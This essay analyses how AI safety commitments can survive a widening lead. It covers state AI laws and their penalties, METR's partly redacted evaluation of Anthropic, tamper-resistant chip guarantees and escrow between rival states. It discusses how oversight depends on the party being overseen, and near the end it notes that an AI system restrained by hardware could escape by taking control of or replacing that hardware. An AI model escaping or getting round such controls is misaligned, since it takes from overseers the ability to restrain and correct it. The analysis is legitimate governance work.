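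The delays of late 2026 show that a developer can hold back even when its rivals are close. Amodei's explanation is that slowing down has become more useful. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the risks of later systems, while today's models give researchers a lot to study. The danger had also grown. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which evenly matched firms can sustain restraint once racing becomes dangerous enough.

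Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that American companies are less worried about being overtaken because Chinese developers have started to fall behind. If so, the wider gap made restraint less risky for American companies, but this is a guess about their motives.

The value of a lead depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lead of 6 to 12 months over China would give American developers a useful part of that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. In that case, even the leading country would use up its lead long before the work was finished, and would need an agreement with its rivals.

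In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that a leading company can raise standards at other companies. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the recruiting method works, though less powerfully, for companies that are not leading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race as well as to be careful, and that this is a bad trade if even the best current practices are inadequate.

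The pressure Amodei describes could also help keep a leader's promises in force, but only while the leader has serious rivals. Employees and customers who object to a broken promise have more influence if they can move to a company that is nearly as good. A clear lead would therefore make a promise easier both to keep and to break. No one can tell from the record since 2023 which effect is stronger, because the leading developers have stayed so close together. Anthropic has promised in writing to delay an unsafe model if the company ever has a clear lead, but its board could remove that promise once its rivals had fallen behind.

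## Ways to make AI commitments outlast a widening gap

Lawmakers, researchers and some developers have proposed ways to put promises like Anthropic's partly beyond the stronger party's control. Courts could enforce them, outsiders could check them, computer chips could carry them out, or a third party could hold assets that the stronger party would lose by breaking its word. Each of these methods lasts only if the stronger party cannot easily undo it, and if what that party would lose by breaking its promise keeps up with what it would gain.

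### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). California's attorney general can now take disputes like those raised by the Midas Project to court.

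New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so officials could make the duties more specific without a new law.

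Most major AI companies have agreed to follow a European Union code of practice, under which they write and apply a safety framework. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls the code non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure. But the duties behind it are binding because they come from the EU's AI Act, and a company that ignores the code must show that it meets them another way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

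The table shows the largest penalty for one violation as a share of a developer's annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | California ($1 million) | New York, repeat violation ($3 million) | EU (3% or €15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | At least 3% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3% |

A fixed penalty soon becomes trivial in such a fast-growing industry. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. At that rate, a fixed fine shrinks by almost four-fifths relative to revenue in a year. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million every 40 minutes. If delaying a model by a week cost OpenAI only 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $2.5 million, so paying one California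 fine would be cheaper than waiting.

Besides the fine, a violation could hurt a developer's standing with customers and investors, who would find a court's judgement harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation. California's law also protects employees who report dangers. This protection matters more as the gap between developers and regulators widens, because employees understand the newest models better than any official does.

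A law that holds companies to their own written commitments gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop if a model fails a stated test, while another promises to "take appropriate steps". If each releases a dangerous model that fails the test, only the first has clearly broken the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can also rewrite its SB 53 framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to promise less by setting minimum standards themselves, but they would need officials able to write those standards and keep them current.

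Companies can also influence the laws. Before passing SB 53, California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. New York also cut its penalties by 90%, and the New York Law Journal (2025) reports that technology companies had pressed the governor hard to soften the bill.

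The federal government could undo more. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could override one. Legal duties are therefore most likely to survive a widening gap where penalties rise with revenue and the developer's political influence rises more slowly.

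### Inspectors who depend on the company

A penalty deters only if somebody can detect the violation. Chatham House contrasts the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with the $527 billion that large cloud companies were expected to invest worldwide in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a related concern about a proposed US framework that would require a government test before each release. The testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The test would therefore restrain developers less if they released models faster than the testers could examine them.

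Some developers have invited in private inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access", a step towards the outside evaluation that it and five other companies promised in the White House accord. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, which would narrow the gap between developer and overseer.

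METR's first assessment under close access shows how much an inspector can still depend on the company it inspects. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

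Readers can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted material but could not reveal the material. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

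Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but this reason for withholding details becomes stronger as a company's lead grows, because the evidence that would best show whether a developer was pulling dangerously far ahead is also what its rivals would most like to have. One remedy would be to give the full evidence to a government agency, or to a second evaluator bound to secrecy, so the public would not have to rely on one group's judgement.

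The inspection did reveal some new information. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report added that the company had plausibly passed that level, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but judged that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

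METR had also contradicted Anthropic before getting this much access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is a fair reply to the charge that it is too friendly, but it doesn't address the lack of authority.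 Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. METR could then tell the public, but the harm to Anthropic would depend on how much its customers, staff and regulators cared. That harm would shrink if a wider lead left them with no alternative to Anthropic.

Anthropic itself has proposed stronger arrangements. According to The Decoder, the company wants federal law to require evaluators with no financial ties to the developers they examine. Its plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one. It would also let the authorities block risky models.

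*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. That body can fine and expel its members, and the law requires nearly all brokers who trade with the public to belong, so they cannot leave and keep trading. Without similar legal backing, the strongest developer could leave an AI standards body whenever it disliked the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without supporting measures, such as a duty to fix the faults the testers find.

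### Guarantees built into chips

States are less likely than companies to admit a rival's inspectors, and no court has authority over them. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would instead build some of the checking into AI chips. Each chip would carry a small extra processor that let others verify what the chip had done and what it would do. A protective casing would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how such chips could either report on what a country was doing or block anything that broke agreed rules. The rules might require safety tests, or limit how far one country could get ahead of another.

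Countries would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories and closely examine one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices, this sampling would catch at least one 63% of the time. It would catch a single compromised device only 0.1% of the time, and one device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Other checks, such as randomly assigning chips to buyers and tracking them after sale, would have to address that risk.

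Aarne and Petrie conclude from a simple model that an agreement built on these chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions. The chips and inspectors make cheating easier to detect, and the prospect of retaliation makes it unattractive. An invented example shows how this could fail. Suppose cheating would be worth 50 to a country if nobody noticed, the chance of detection is 63%, and other countries would respond to detected cheating by imposing a loss of 100. On average, cheating is then worth

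0.37 × 50 − 0.63 × 100 = −44.5,

so the country complies. If it grows so strong that the others can impose a loss of only 20, cheating is worth 5.9 and the country cheats, although the chips work as well as before.

An agreement depends less on retaliation when the chips themselves enforce its rules. A country that wanted to cheat would first have to defeat the chips' protections or build other chips, which gives its rivals time to respond before the gap widens further. Cheating gets harder as a country moves more of its computing onto these chips. It gets easier again if the country's AI becomes good at defeating the protections, or if better methods let the country build dangerous models on the older chips it still holds.

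Engineers have not yet solved the hardest parts. Commercial security features face weaker attackers than a determined state, and the science of protecting hardware against physical tampering is much less developed than cryptography. Countries might also fear that the chips' designers had hidden a weakness in them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the chips together, or each contribute a processor and accept a result only if the two agreed. Even then, governments would have to register chip factories and large data centres, control existing stocks of powerful chips and renegotiate which chips the rules covered as technology changed.

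### A leading state that promises restraint

A leading state might also limit itself without waiting for a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The aim is to avoid the kind of preventive war that Fearon modelled. Patell and Guest think such power may not be possible, but a rival that believed in it could still attack.

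Two problems could keep AI commitments from lasting as the gap widens. A penalty for breaking them that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The government that has to keep the promise may also differ from the one that made it, because leaders are replaced and power can change their aims.

In the model, a government that wants to dominate others keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as dominance is worth. If dominance is worth 100 to it, the threat of losing a reputation worth 30 will not stop it, but the threat of losing assets worth 120 will. The rival does not need to know whether the government is peaceful or aggressive, because either kind would keep the promise when facing that loss. Money that the leader spends now and can never recover does not help, because an aggressive government would spend it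 to avoid an attack and then break its promise later without losing anything more.

| Device | What a breach would cost | What a wider gap does to that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Lost trust at home and abroad | Reduces it, as the leader needs other countries less |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets | The assets | Reduces it, unless the assets grow with the leader's wealth and stay out of its reach |
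| Weapons that work only in response to an attack | Time and effort to defeat the locks or build other weapons | Reduces it if AI makes either task easier |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | The assets, such as military data centres | May increase it, unless the leader can build replacements without the mechanism |

AI chips might make better collateral than cash. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked another country. The United States would lose little by leaving the chips there indefinitely, and losing them would hurt it more as its economy came to depend on them. But the United States might be able to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

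Each device has difficulties. Governments would argue over what counted as an attack, and each would favour a definition it could secretly evade. An adversary might trick an automatic system into shutting down American assets when no attack had happened. The strongest devices require a country to give up some sovereignty, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today.

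The United States could start with smaller steps, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems, and requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force. Patell and Guest consider each of these weak on its own. The wording of a consultation requirement would also matter. One past war powers bill covered only combat that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over sooner.

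Weak measures can still prevent a war if the rival is unsure what to expect. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units by attacking and 100 if the leader dominated it. The rival attacks if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. If the leader's promises lower its estimate from 25% to 15%, it stays at peace. The rival may also need reassurance only until it catches up. But if it is certain that the leader will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it, Patell and Guest think reassurance would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs.

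### Whether to bind early

These devices are easier to demand while the weaker side still has leverage. A regulator can insist on inspection rights while a developer needs its approval, and a rival state can ask for collateral while it has something to offer. Mohseni's model leads to the same advice for people dealing with AI systems. But acting early does not guarantee good terms. California and New York softened their laws before either took effect, so the developers already had considerable influence.

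People who write rules early also know the least about what they are regulating. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it had been hard to design the right policies before AI's radical effects had appeared. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore focused on steps that kept options open, such as transparency laws, which he thought were not enough. New York's legislators first defined large developers by the computing power they used, but have already had to switch to revenue.

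The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on how one unclear definition is read. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Legislators can amend such a definition, but it would be much harder to change if it were built into millions of chips. Patell and Guest warn that technology able to lock in an AI system's principles permanently could also lock in badly chosen or malicious ones.

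Chatham House expects that durable international rules may emerge only after a crisis, when governments find inaction worse than cooperating. Waiting could have advantages, since governments would know more by then and might accept stricter terms. But they might also face a developer or state that no longer needed to bargain with them.

Early rules that fix who has which rights and leave technical details open would resolve part of the disagreement. Danger thresholds require someone to predict how the next model will work, but an inspector's right of access, protection for whistleblowers and a penalty set as a share of revenue do not. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, according to another California Legislature analysis.

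When an agreement leaves details to be settled later, the stronger party gets repeated chances to weaken the terms, so the power to change them matters as much as the original wording. A sensible precaution would be to let the overseer tighten a rule alone but require a public decision to loosen it. This suits a developer and its regulator better than rival states, because neither state would let the other tighten its obligations.

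### Devices and the will to comply

A strong enough party that does not want to comply can defeat every device described here. It can get the law changed, expel inspectors, build unregistered chips or seize the assets in escrow. Defeating several devices together takes more time and resources, but each still depends on a court, an inspector or a foreign government, and the stronger party might become too powerful for any of them to restrain. An AI system that people try to restrain with hardware could also escape that restraint if it became able to control or replace the hardware.

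On this view, the devices are most useful to a party that wants to keep its word but faces pressure to break it. In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws that would bind his own company, including mandatory audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A developer that fears losing ground to careless rivals has good reason to want such laws, because they would restrain those rivals too. A leader may also favour rules that it can meet more cheaply than its followers, so its support does not prove good faith.

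The strongest reply is that willingness can change, and commitment devices matter most when it does. Japan's naval treaties lost their defenders within a few years, and a company's board or a country's government can change as quickly. Leaders who are willing now can set up arrangements that their successors would have to dismantle in public. Repealing a law takes votes, and replacing guaranteed chips takes factories and time. A private evaluator's access offers much less protection, because a new chief executive could end it with a single decision.
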